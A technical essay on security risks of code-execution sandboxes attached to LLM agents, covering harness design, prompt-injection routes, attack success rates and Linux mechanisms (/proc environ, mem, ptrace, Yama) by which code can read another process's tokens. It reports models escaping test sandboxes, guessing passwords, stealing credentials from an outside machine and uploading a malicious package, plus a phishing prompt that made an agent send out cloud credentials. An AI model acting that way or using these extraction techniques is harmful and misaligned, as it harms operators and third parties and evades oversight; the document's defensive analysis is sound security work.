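# Security risks of code-execution sandboxes attached to LLM agents

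## What a code-execution sandbox is and what it holds

A code-execution sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which an AI agent runs the programs it writes. An agent is a large language model (LLM) joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening a file, querying a database or running a command. This software, known as the *harness*, calls the model, routes the model's requests to the right tool and applies the permissions that the operator has set. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes the harness as the layer that supplies orchestration logic, constraints and feedback loops.

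Many companies that offer agents use a *managed sandbox*, which a provider creates, runs and deletes for them, instead of building their own. This is convenient, but it puts code that no person has reviewed next to whatever the sandbox needs to do its work, which can include credentials for other systems. If an outsider steers what the agent writes, for instance by prompt injection (placing instructions in content that the model reads and then follows), the outsider's code runs in the same place as those credentials.

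### Why agents run code

Language models are unreliable at mechanical computation, such as counting the Rs in "strawberry". Bhardwaj (2026), an OpenAI engineer, uses this example in *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on building sandboxes for agents. He suspects that early ChatGPT struggled with such questions because training data rarely includes the letter counts of particular words. A one-line program can count the letters correctly. The model can also write programs for larger jobs, such as finding the best-selling products in a spreadsheet, drawing a chart or producing a PDF, and then read the results.

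Developers also give models sandboxes because of how the models are trained. A grader can check a program's output, so developers can reward a model for code that solves the task. Over many attempts, the model learns when to run code and how to write code that works. As Bhardwaj points out, the model cannot use this skill in a product that has nowhere to run code.

One cycle of the agent loop goes as follows:

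1. The harness sends the user's request to the model, along with a description of the available tools.
2. The model judges that computation would help and replies with a structured request, which contains the code or command to run.
3. The harness reads that request and passes the code to the sandbox.
4. The sandbox runs the code and collects what it printed, any error messages and a return code, which is zero if the run succeeded.
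5. The harness hands these results to the model, which either answers the user or asks for another run.

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Code execution tool*, describes the company's hosted version, in which steps 3 to 5 all happen on Anthropic's servers and the customer's program receives a record of the commands and their results. The customer can download files that the code leaves in a designated output directory, and all other files stay on the servers. A customer can return to the same container (defined below) in a later request. Anthropic saves the container's state after about five minutes without activity, and a new request can restore it up to 30 days after the container was created.

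Whatever the code prints goes directly into the text that the model reads, so a program that prints a password reveals it to the model. A sandbox can also remain after the request that started it has ended, so files from one task may still be there during the next.

### Processes, users and tokens

A *process* is a running program together with the memory it is using. Linux, the operating system in the sandboxes below, gives each process a number called the process ID. The first process to start gets number 1, and in these sandboxes it launches the others.

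Each process also has a *user ID*, a number that identifies its owner. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these IDs to determine what a process may do with files and shared resources, according to the Linux man page *credentials(7)*. The kernel skips most of these checks for *root*, the administrative user. Becoming root does not amount to controlling the kernel because, as Bhardwaj stresses, root's programs run outside it, although root may be able to read secrets that ordinary users cannot.

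An *environment variable* is a named piece of text that a process receives when it starts, typically a setting such as a folder path or a server address. According to the Linux manual page *environ(7)*, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment. Programs that a process launches therefore receive any secrets in its environment by default.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for *bearer tokens*, defines them as credentials that anyone who has them can use, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief who copies a token can therefore use it just as its owner can, until it expires or someone revokes it.

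Providers build sandboxes from containers, virtual machines or both. A *container* is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a private view of files, network and other processes, usually with limits on memory and computing time. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, as Ubuntu's *What are containers?* notes. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Both isolate the sandbox as a whole, but they don't isolate the processes inside it from one another. Those processes are separated mostly by the ordinary Linux rules about users and permissions.

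### Inside two managed sandboxes

Researchers have examined the sandboxes behind OpenAI's and Microsoft's chat products from the inside, largely by asking the assistant to run commands that list the contents. Neither company has published a full description of its sandbox.

The most complete account of ChatGPT's data-analysis feature is Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 technical brief from the security company Trend Micro. Park found that when a conversation needed code or a file upload, ChatGPT launched a container running Debian, a common version of Linux. The code runner was a Jupyter kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel), a process that keeps a Python session open between snippets so that variables from earlier steps remain available. The control process was a small web application that received files and code from OpenAI's servers, passed the code to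 the Jupyter kernel and sent back the results. Uploaded files and files the model made went into one folder, /mnt/data. The sandbox had no internet access.

The accounts differ on how far OpenAI separated the control process from the code being run. An older process listing in the blog post *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* shows the control process and the Jupyter kernels running under a single user, "sandbox". In *OpenAI public bug bounty*, Willison quotes OpenAI's 2024 guidance that researchers should expect "sandbox" to be the only user in the process list. Park, however, writes that only root could access the control application's folder. Park also persuaded ChatGPT to package the application's source code for download, so the restriction cannot have prevented all reading.

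Skadi Labs, a personal site, has published some environment variables from a ChatGPT sandbox image that OpenAI built in December 2025. They contain routine configuration details: memory settings, the image's name and build date, and the locations of Jupyter's files.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Ori Lahav, Rubrik Zero Labs, 2026) lists the processes in the sandbox of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells with its office software.

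| Process | User | Function |
|---|---|---|
| entrypoint.sh (process 1) | root | starts everything else |
| Jupyter kernel | ubuntu | runs the model's code |
| goclientapp | ubuntu | control process: receives code and moves files in and out |
| httpproxyapp | ubuntu | proxy for web traffic |
| Apache Tika | ubuntu | extracts text from documents |

Bernard (2025), in *How we Rooted Copilot*, examined an earlier version of the same sandbox for the company Eye Security. Code arrived as a short web request, the control process, goclientapp, passed it to Jupyter, and the output went back the same way. Bernard found outgoing traffic switched off and guessed that Microsoft had included the proxy for a later release. A year later, Lahav also found no internet connection and no working name lookup. Environment variables directed web traffic to the local proxy, which refused every request. The folder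 for user files, again /mnt/data, was a directory on the host machine's disk that Microsoft had made visible inside the container.

The user column shows that the control process, which takes instructions from the provider, ran under the same account as the code that the model wrote. Lahav considered the control process a poor target because taking it over would bring no new privileges. That is right for an attacker who wants to become root, but the shared account helps an attacker who wants a secret that the control process holds in memory.

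Lahav later found that Copilot's sandbox was an instance of Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, which anyone can rent from Microsoft, and that a rented session contained the same files and services. Microsoft's public documentation therefore helps explain how Copilot's sandbox is created and destroyed. Microsoft keeps a pool of pre-started, isolated sandboxes, assigns one when an application asks, and destroys it after a set period of idleness. According to Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes*, each request carries a session identifier, which the pool uses to send related work to the same session. The application chooses the identifier, such as a user or conversation ID, and must ensure that nobody can reach another person's session by supplying that person's identifier.

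Anthropic's coding agent has a similar sandbox. In a personal blog post, *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web’s Sandbox*, cw00h (2025) found a supervising program running as process 1 inside a container that ran inside a virtual machine. That sandbox did allow outgoing web traffic.

These chat sandboxes are fairly bare, but developers who build their own agents tend to put more in theirs. *Sandbox Agents*, OpenAI's guide to its toolkit for building such agents, covers sandboxes that start with code repositories, cloud storage folders, environment variables and user accounts, and that can open network ports for previews. OpenAI says an agent may need credentials for package managers, storage or other services. It advises developers to keep these out of prompts and task files, and to have the runtime or the sandbox provider inject them instead. This keeps the credentials out of the model's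 instructions, but any that the runtime injects as environment variables are still inside the sandbox.

### What a sandbox protects, and from what

A "secure sandbox" can mean one that protects the host machine, other customers and the provider's network from the code running inside it. It can also mean one that protects secrets stored in the sandbox from that same code.

Vendors have mostly designed sandboxes to protect what is outside them. Bhardwaj raises two typical concerns, that an overzealous agent could try to become root to finish its task and that an escape on a shared machine could expose another user's data. In the bug-bounty rules Willison quotes, OpenAI puts running code inside the sandbox out of scope because it is "an intended product feature", and asks anyone who claims to have run code outside it for evidence. In *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*,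 Microsoft recommends its sessions for code that could harm "the host system or other users" and places each session behind a virtual-machine boundary. Such boundaries can fail, and Lahav got from Copilot's sandbox onto the host through a flaw that Microsoft has since fixed.

This approach makes sense as long as the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing. Park assumed that attackers would usually target the user's documents and conversations in ChatGPT's sandbox, because the code and data that came with it were not sensitive. Bernard tested the assumption on Copilot's sandbox by becoming root and searching the parts that had been off limits. Bernard reported gaining "absolutely nothing", having found no files in root's home folder and no interesting logs.

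Isolating a sandbox does not stop code inside it from misusing credentials it can access. Microsoft lets customers who supply their own container give its sessions access to a *managed identity*, a cloud account that Azure maintains so that software can log in to other services. This access is off by default, and Microsoft warns that if a customer turns it on, any code in the session can create tokens for that identity. The code can do this without leaving the virtual machine, so even a flawless virtual-machine boundary would not prevent it.

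*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial credential vault, defines secret protection through properties that a tester can check from inside the sandbox. "Non-observability" requires that running code cannot read the credential from its environment, the headers of its own web requests or the usual places on disk. "No ambient identity" requires that the sandbox has no cloud identity of its own that could stand in for the credential. The tests covered environment variables, 12 well-known credential files, folders where platforms mount secrets, and the local addresses from which cloud machines fetch temporary credentials. These properties are a much more useful standard than "isolated", but the definition of non-observability omits the memory of other processes, so a sandbox could satisfy it while a nearby control process held a live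 token in memory.

### A running example

Suppose a company gives its staff a data-analysis assistant. An employee asks it to compare this year's sales with last year's, using spreadsheets in her online file store. The assistant's harness, which runs on the company's servers, requests a managed sandbox.

- The **code runner** is a Jupyter kernel, which executes the Python that the model writes.
- The **control process** receives code from the provider and returns the output. It holds a *session token* in its memory, a bearer token with which it identifies itself to the provider.
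- The **forwarded token** is a bearer token for the employee's file store. The harness passes it into the code runner's environment so that the Python code can fetch the spreadsheets on her behalf.

In this invented example, the code runner and the control process share one ordinary user account, as they did in Copilot's sandbox. Network rules allow connections only to the provider and the file store. The example adds two kinds of token to the Copilot layout, and Lahav and Bernard do not report finding either kind there. However, OpenAI expects developers to supply credentials like the one for the user's storage.

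The model's code doesn't need the session token, so a better design could put that token out of reach without breaking anything. The forwarded token is harder to protect because the code is meant to use it. As long as the Python program fetches the spreadsheets itself, any code that runs in its place can read the same token and open any of the employee's other files that the token allows.

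## How an attacker comes to direct the code

An attacker can get their own code to run in place of that Python program in several ways. They can plant instructions in something the model reads, trick the employee into pasting them, or hide code in a software package that the program installs. A caller with enough permission in the company's cloud account can send commands to the sandbox without involving the model. Models have also tried to obtain credentials to finish a task, with no attacker present.

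### Text that the model reads

A model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. For example, a supplier might send the employee a spreadsheet in which one cell contains an instruction to collect every other file in her store. The assistant's code prints the sheet, and the model reads the cell. If the model complies, its next program carries out the supplier's instruction using the employee's token. This is *indirect* prompt injection, and the user may never see the instructions.

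Almost anything an agent reads can carry an attacker's instructions, including web pages and emails. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also lists code repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), files of standing instructions for coding agents, and replies from connected tools. Researchers used such instructions to attack Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on a project. Vetting a tool doesn't help much if nobody vets the data it loads. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file. Instructions that get into an agent's saved memory are worse, because the agent reloads them each time it starts.

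An attacker can even plant instructions in an error log by triggering an error, because programs often log the input that caused it. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build output, then had agents built on eight models investigate them. Shah tested each model on each attack five times, using a harness that intercepted commands instead of running them. When the agents were free to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of runs, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When they were told to report problems without fixing them, the rate was 30% for Llama and below 2% for every other model.

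Sonnet's result of zero is only partly reassuring, because Sonnet still issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of runs. Shah's harness identified dangerous commands by pattern matching, which Shah calls brittle. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text without the log formatting around it.

### A prompt that the user pastes

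In February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker in an internal Anthropic exercise emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the employee believed it and ran the prompt. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps included reading the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 retries of the prompt.

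Repeated runs of a single prompt show that a low average success rate means little once an attacker has found a prompt that works. They cannot establish how often phishing works in general.

Anthropic attributes the result to how its model-level defences work. They compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier (a model that flags suspicious text or actions) had nothing unusual to flag. The engineers add that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A careful contractor might have asked why a setup step sent credentials outside the company, but many would not. In the engineers' view, only limits on the environment work in this situation: network rules that block the outgoing request, and file permissions that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

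After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Code that bypasses the model

A sandbox can run hostile code even if the model behaves perfectly. Installing a software package brings in strangers' code, which has the same access to the sandbox as the model's own code. If the data-analysis assistant installs a charting library whose latest release contains malware, the malware can read the forwarded token as soon as it runs. The usual precautions are pinning the version, verifying signatures and reviewing the source. As Anthropic points out, these address malicious code but not malicious text that the model might take as instructions.

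A repository can also contain commands that the harness runs by itself. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that allowed this. In the simplest, a project's settings file defined a *hook*, a command that runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read such settings until the developer accepts the folder as trusted.

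Attackers can also use cloud permissions to direct the code. Some services, such as Amazon's agent-hosting platform AgentCore, let any identity with the right permission run commands in a sandbox. These commands bypass the model, so training or filtering cannot make it refuse them. This route requires more of the attacker than injection does. Shah contrasts log injection, which needs only an error message, with eight attacks on Amazon's Bedrock service described by the security company XM Cyber, all of which need permission to change the cloud configuration. Cloud permissions are therefore mainly a route for insiders and for attackers who have already stolen an identity.

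### A model that looks for access on its own

In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report published with the model), Anthropic describes attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored during internal use. In a separate case, an intermediate version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service during a test. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open.

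In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system. The model accidentally disabled its target, then tried eight times to quit and couldn't. The test environment had internet access by mistake. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model found an outside organisation's machine, took a password from a file there, used it to gain administrator access and collected more credentials. Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to think the machine was part of the exercise.

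Anthropic had already disclosed three similar incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It began looking for them after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. An agent running unattended at one company can therefore put malicious code into packages that another company's software depends on.

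Newer models do this less often in tests. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

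### What a small success rate adds up to

Developers train models to resist injection, and the best models have become much better at it. Anthropic reports that attackers on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.1%, this gives 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The chance passes 50% at about 693 attempts, which is not many for an attacker who can send emails automatically.

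The table compares the formula with published results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 figures come from the Fable 5.1 system card, in which Anthropic reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
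| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |

Only the last two rows come from the same test, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Scores also depend on how new the attacks are. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures showing that Opus 5 had scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the newer benchmark. Other developers' models did worse on the updated version. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and in 24 to 53% of cases against most of the rest.

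The formula mostly overestimates the risk because some tasks are easier to attack than others. If 5% of an agent's tasks have a weakness that each attempt has a 2% chance of exploiting, and the rest are immune, the average success rate per attempt is 0.1%, the same as for Opus 4.7. But the overall chance of a break after 100 attempts is only 4.3% and can never exceed 5%. For a company whose assistant performs one of the weak tasks, however, the chance after 100 attempts is 87%.

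Attempts are not always independent, which can also help the attacker. Attempts that reuse one text tend to succeed or fail together, as the phishing exercise showed, so an attacker who finds a text that works can send it to everyone. Attackers can also learn from their failures. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that this attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5. *Probes*, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, cut this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 with probes, it succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and at least once in 36 scenarios.

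Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because real attackers don't know their target so well and risk detection with every try, which is a fair reason not to read the percentages as forecasts. The same system card reports that with probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, none of the attacks in 110 web-browsing scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1. This is encouraging, but such results cover only the attacks that someone thought to test. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted.

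### Asking the user for permission

Many harnesses ask the user before the agent runs a command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness. But an attacker's request appears among many harmless ones, and the user is used to approving them. NVIDIA warns of the same habit and adds that a harness can't track what a program does once it has started, so a user who approves a script also approves whatever the script launches.

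Anthropic has since automated many of these decisions with a classifier, in a feature called auto mode. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic describes it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

### Expecting the model to refuse harmful code

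*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) introduced CIRCLE, an early benchmark that tested whether models would decline to run code that abuses the sandbox itself. Its 1,260 prompts called for code to exhaust the sandbox's processor time, memory or disk. Sixty asked for this directly, and the other 1,200 combined 60 more tasks with 20 innocent-sounding pretexts, such as calibrating a server. Chua ran the prompts on seven OpenAI and Google models with their providers' code interpreters. GPT-4.1 sorted each result into one of six outcomes: refusal, a safer alternative, a question to the user, inadequate code, successful execution or a timeout.

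The models rarely refused. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often, on 7.1% of tasks, but also completed the most, at 70.2%. GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% and completed 43.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro timed out on 65.1%, partly because Google stopped code after 30 seconds.

Chua concludes that innocent pretexts substantially weaken the models' defences, but the evidence for this is mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed more of the direct requests than of the disguised ones (25.0% against 16.0%), though the disguised ones timed out far more often. One of the tested models also served as the judge, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, notes that there is no statistic on how reliable the judgements were. An honest analyst might want many of the tasks done, such as creating a million small data tables, so a model that runs them has not clearly failed. CIRCLE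 is best read as evidence that the models of 2025 seldom refused to run wasteful code. It did not test theft of secrets.

Software can inspect the code instead of leaving the decision to the model, but disguised code can get past any check based on how the code looks.

### Treating all code as hostile

It is safest for a designer to assume that all code in the sandbox is hostile, including code that the model wrote for an honest user. Most of it will be harmless, but the sandbox cannot reliably distinguish harmless code from hostile code. Anthropic drew much the same conclusion from its own incidents and advises developers to contain the environment first and steer the model second. Meta's Rule of Two, which limits the powers an agent may combine, is likewise based on the assumption that injection will sometimes work. Training, probes and approvals are still worth having because they make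 a takeover rarer, but they don't limit what the attacker gets when one succeeds.

The company with the data-analysis assistant therefore has to plan for a Python program that misuses the forwarded token, then searches the sandbox for anything else of value, starting with the session token.

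## How one process can read another's memory

In the running example, the attacker's code runs in the code runner and the session token is in the control process. Linux normally keeps the memory of two processes apart, but it lets one process inspect another, mainly for debugging. Whether the attacker's code can do this depends on the user and privileges each process runs with, and on a few settings that an operator can change.

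### Virtual memory

Programs read and write memory using *virtual addresses*, which the processor translates into physical locations using tables that the kernel maintains separately for each process. The same address can therefore lead to different data in the code runner and the control process. Unless the two share memory, no address in one leads to the other's data. The code runner can reach the control process's data only by making a *system call*, which is a program's request for the kernel to do something.

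The kernel grants some of these requests because debuggers and crash reporters need them. Espe, in *Diving into /proc/[pid]/mem*, gives an example from an internship at Cloudflare. After a crash, a logging library had to read its own process's memory through the kernel to turn addresses in the error log into function names.

Encrypting the token in memory would do little to protect it. The control process has to send a bearer token's exact characters with each request, so they are in memory as plain text before the network connection encrypts them. The control process could keep the token encrypted between requests, which would defeat a quick search for text that looks like a token. But it would still need the decryption key, and an attacker who copied all of its memory would get both the key and the encrypted token.

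Some credentials avoid this problem. For instance, ssh-agent holds a user's private keys and signs login requests for other programs, so those programs never need the keys. A bearer token can't be protected this way, because whichever process sends the token must hold it. The designer can only choose which process that is and whether it runs inside the sandbox.

### What /proc exposes

The kernel generates the contents of /proc on request, although /proc looks like an ordinary folder. Each process has a subfolder there, named after its process ID. Three of the files in that subfolder pose the greatest risk of exposing secrets.

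The file *environ* shows the environment variables that the process received when its current program started. Later changes do not appear in it, according to the Linux manual page *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). If an operator supplies a token as an environment variable, anyone who can open this file can read both the token and the variable's name.

The file *maps* lists the address range and permissions of each memory region the process is using. It doesn't contain the data in those regions, but it shows where another process can look for it. The manual page *proc_pid_maps(5)* lists labels for the *stack*, where a program keeps the working data of its current functions, and the *heap*, where it keeps data it creates as it runs. Tokens usually end up on the heap. The two heap regions in the manual's example total about 4 megabytes, which a program can search almost instantly.

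The file *mem* gives access to the contents of a process's memory. A reader moves to an address and copies the bytes stored there. Programs can mark parts of their own memory as unreadable, but Espe found that reads through this file bypass such marks, so a program cannot protect a token that way.

### The kernel's access rule

Before a process can open these files for another process, the kernel runs a *ptrace access mode check*, named after ptrace, the system call that debuggers use. The check has two levels. The *read* level covers operations that the kernel's developers consider less dangerous, including opening environ and maps. The *attach* level covers more dangerous ones, such as taking control of another process with a debugger. According to *proc_pid_mem(5)* (2026), opening mem requires the attach level, even just to read it.

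The manual page *ptrace(2)* sets out the check in full. Much of it concerns *capabilities*, which are individual pieces of root's power that the kernel can grant or withhold separately. The one that matters here is CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the power to inspect other users' processes. When a caller tries to open one of the files of a target process, the kernel proceeds as follows:

1. If the caller and the target are the same process, it allows access at once.
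2. It compares their identities. A process has three user IDs (real, effective and saved), which let it switch identity temporarily, and three matching group IDs. All three of the target's user IDs must equal the caller's user ID, and all three of its group IDs must equal the caller's group ID. If any differs, the kernel refuses, unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
3. It looks at the target's *dumpable* flag, which also controls whether the kernel may save the target's memory to disk after a crash. If the flag has any value but 1, the kernel refuses, again unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
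4. It compares capabilities. The caller must have every capability that the target has, or else CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
5. It consults any extra security modules that the operator has installed, and each of these can refuse.

If no earlier check has refused access, the kernel allows it. An ordinary process needs no special privilege to read the memory of another ordinary process that belongs to the same user and group.

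The capabilities in steps 2 to 4 count only if the caller holds them in the target's *user namespace*, a group of processes with its own user IDs and privileges. A process can therefore be root inside a container without being root on the host.

#### Yama and the gap between environ and mem

Yama is a security module that tightens step 5. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* justifies it with a case much like the running example: an attacker who takes over a user's chat program can read credentials from that user's browser or login sessions. Yama's ptrace_scope setting has four values.

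| ptrace_scope | Who can open another process's mem file |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process that passes steps 1 to 4 |
| 1 (the default) | The target's parent or an earlier ancestor, a process that the target has nominated, or a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 2 | Only a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 3 | No other process, and nobody can change the setting back |

Yama restricts only operations at the attach level. With ptrace_scope at 1, the code runner can no longer open the control process's mem file, but it can still open environ and maps. An operator who tests the sandbox by trying to attach a debugger would find the attempt blocked and might conclude that the processes cannot read each other's secrets.

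Tests on a real agent platform found the same kind of gap. In April 2026 an automated agent called Secret Digger examined a container in which GitHub runs coding agents. It found that the container refused direct memory-reading calls but left environ open to processes of the same user, and GitHub published the finding. A related GitHub report, *Same-UID /proc environ key visibility allows cross-process secret metadata exposure*, describes how the agent found the name of a token-related variable in five processes. The agent recorded only names and lengths, and the variable may not have held a secret. But the kernel gives every variable in environ the same protection, so a process that can read the names can also read the values.

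Capabilities can create the same gap. Nakryiko (2025), in *[PATCH] docs,procfs* proposed kernel documentation saying that CAP_PERFMON, a capability for performance monitoring, gives access to other processes' environ and maps but not mem. The proposed wording also implies that reading another process always requires a capability, but the manual and GitHub's tests both show that this is wrong for processes that share a user.

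Yama has other weaknesses. A program can allow any process to debug it, which switches off Yama's restriction for that program, and some programs nominate a crash handler as their debugger. User namespaces weaken Yama too. If the control process moves into a new user namespace to protect itself, any process that stays outside and has the same user ID as the namespace's creator holds every capability over that namespace, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE. With ptrace_scope at 1 or 2, the code runner could then read the control process's memory again.

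#### Reading oneself

Step 1 means that no setting can stop code from reading the memory of its own process. Opening the files in /proc can still fail, because the kernel also applies ordinary file permissions. A programmer in the mailing-list thread *procfs* described a program that could not open its own environ file because the program had extra capabilities, which caused the kernel to make root the file's owner. Hostile code in that program could still look up its environment variables without opening any file.

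### Four cases

The table shows how the rule applies to the data-analysis assistant, assuming the code runner has no special capabilities and did not start the control process.

| Where the secret is, and who wants it | environ | mem |
|---|---|---|
| In the code runner, where the attacker's code runs | Readable | Readable |
| In the control process, under the same user | Readable if the control process is dumpable and has no extra capabilities | Readable on the same conditions if Yama is absent or at 0 |
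| In the control process, under another user | Blocked | Blocked |
| In the control process, and the attacker has root | Readable with CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Readable with CAP_SYS_PTRACE, unless Yama is at 3 |

The forwarded token is in the code runner, so the attacker's Python can read it from an environment variable, as the legitimate program does, without using the mechanisms above. It can also directly read anything that earlier steps left in the Python session, such as a password the model read from a spreadsheet an hour earlier.

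In this example, the session token is in the control process, which runs as the same user as the code runner. If the provider supplied the token as an environment variable, the attacker can read it from environ even where Yama protects the process's memory. If the control process fetched the token over the network after starting, the token is only in memory, and Yama's default setting would protect it.

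A list of processes and their users is not always enough to tell which row of the table applies. *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026) explains that the kernel resets the dumpable flag, by default to 0, when a process changes its effective user ID. A control process that starts as root and then switches to the ordinary user can therefore be unreadable even if nobody intended it. If it launches a new program after switching, as many start-up scripts do, that program is normally dumpable. The shared account in Microsoft's Copilot sandbox is good reason to suspect that the code runner could read the control process, but only a test inside the sandbox could confirm it.

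Running the control process as a separate user prevents the code runner from reading either file, because the code runner then fails the identity comparison regardless of Yama's setting. This does not protect secrets that the start-up script passes to other processes. If a provider puts a token in the container's environment at the start, the code runner inherits it through process 1 unless the script removes it, so an attacker can get the token without reading process 1.

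Root inside a container is weaker than root on an ordinary machine. If the provider has withheld CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the kernel compares user IDs for root as it does for other users, and root cannot open the environ file of another user's process. But root can usually change its own user ID to that of the user who owns the control process, and the same-user rules then apply. Withholding CAP_SYS_PTRACE therefore protects less than it seems to unless the provider also withholds the power to change users.

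### Why clean-up is unreliable

A program can try to delete a secret after using it, which gives an attacker less time to find it. But copies tend to remain, some in places the programmer cannot reach.

People most often try to hide a secret by unsetting its environment variable. A process stores its environment as a list of pointers to text, and unsetting a variable removes the pointer but doesn't erase the text. In a test published by GitHub, a program started with a marker in its environment and then cleared the whole environment, but another process could still read the marker from environ. When the testers launched a program with a clean environment, the secret never appeared. A program in a language such as C can overwrite the original text byte by byte, which removes that copy. The program can also make environ refer to another part of its memory, but anyone who can open mem can still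 read the original text.

Python makes further copies of the token. It duplicates the environment when it starts, and it creates a new string each time code looks up a variable. To send a request, the code joins the token to other text to form a header, and the web library converts the header to bytes and passes them on for encryption. Each step can leave another copy on the heap. Python strings cannot change, so a programmer has no supported way to blank one out. When Python finishes with a string, it frees the memory without wiping it, and the characters stay there until other data overwrites them.

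A program's memory can also be read after it crashes, because the kernel may save a copy in a file called a *core dump* for a developer to examine. Anyone who can read that file can search it for tokens, and the access rule for live processes doesn't apply to it. Programs can mark memory regions for the kernel to leave out of core dumps, and Kaisen Linux's *proc pid smaps* lists the flag that shows this. Copies of a token in regions the programmer didn't think to mark can still end up in the dump.

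A *machine snapshot* that includes memory captures more than a core dump. It stores the full state of a virtual machine at one moment, so that the provider can resume the machine later or quickly start many copies of it. The snapshot software runs outside the virtual machine, so the dumpable flag and Yama have no effect on it. If the provider takes a snapshot after a credential has loaded, every sandbox started from that snapshot contains the credential. It is safer to take the snapshot first and supply secrets afterwards.

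The harm from a leaked secret depends on how long the secret stays valid. If a provider resumed a snapshot weeks later, a one-hour token in it would have expired, but a permanent key would still work.

### Defences inside the sandbox

Running the control process and the code runner as separate users is the most useful of these defences, because it blocks access to both environ and mem and needs no unusual software. It fails if the attacker has CAP_SYS_PTRACE or can exploit a flaw in the software that enforces the separation. The operator also has to check what else the two users share. For example, the control process may have written its token to a log that the code runner can read.

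#### Separate process namespaces

A *process namespace* gives a group of processes its own list of process IDs. If the provider puts the code runner in its own namespace and leaves the control process outside, the code runner has no ID for the control process. The provider must also give the code runner a new /proc, because an old one still shows the processes of the namespace it came from.

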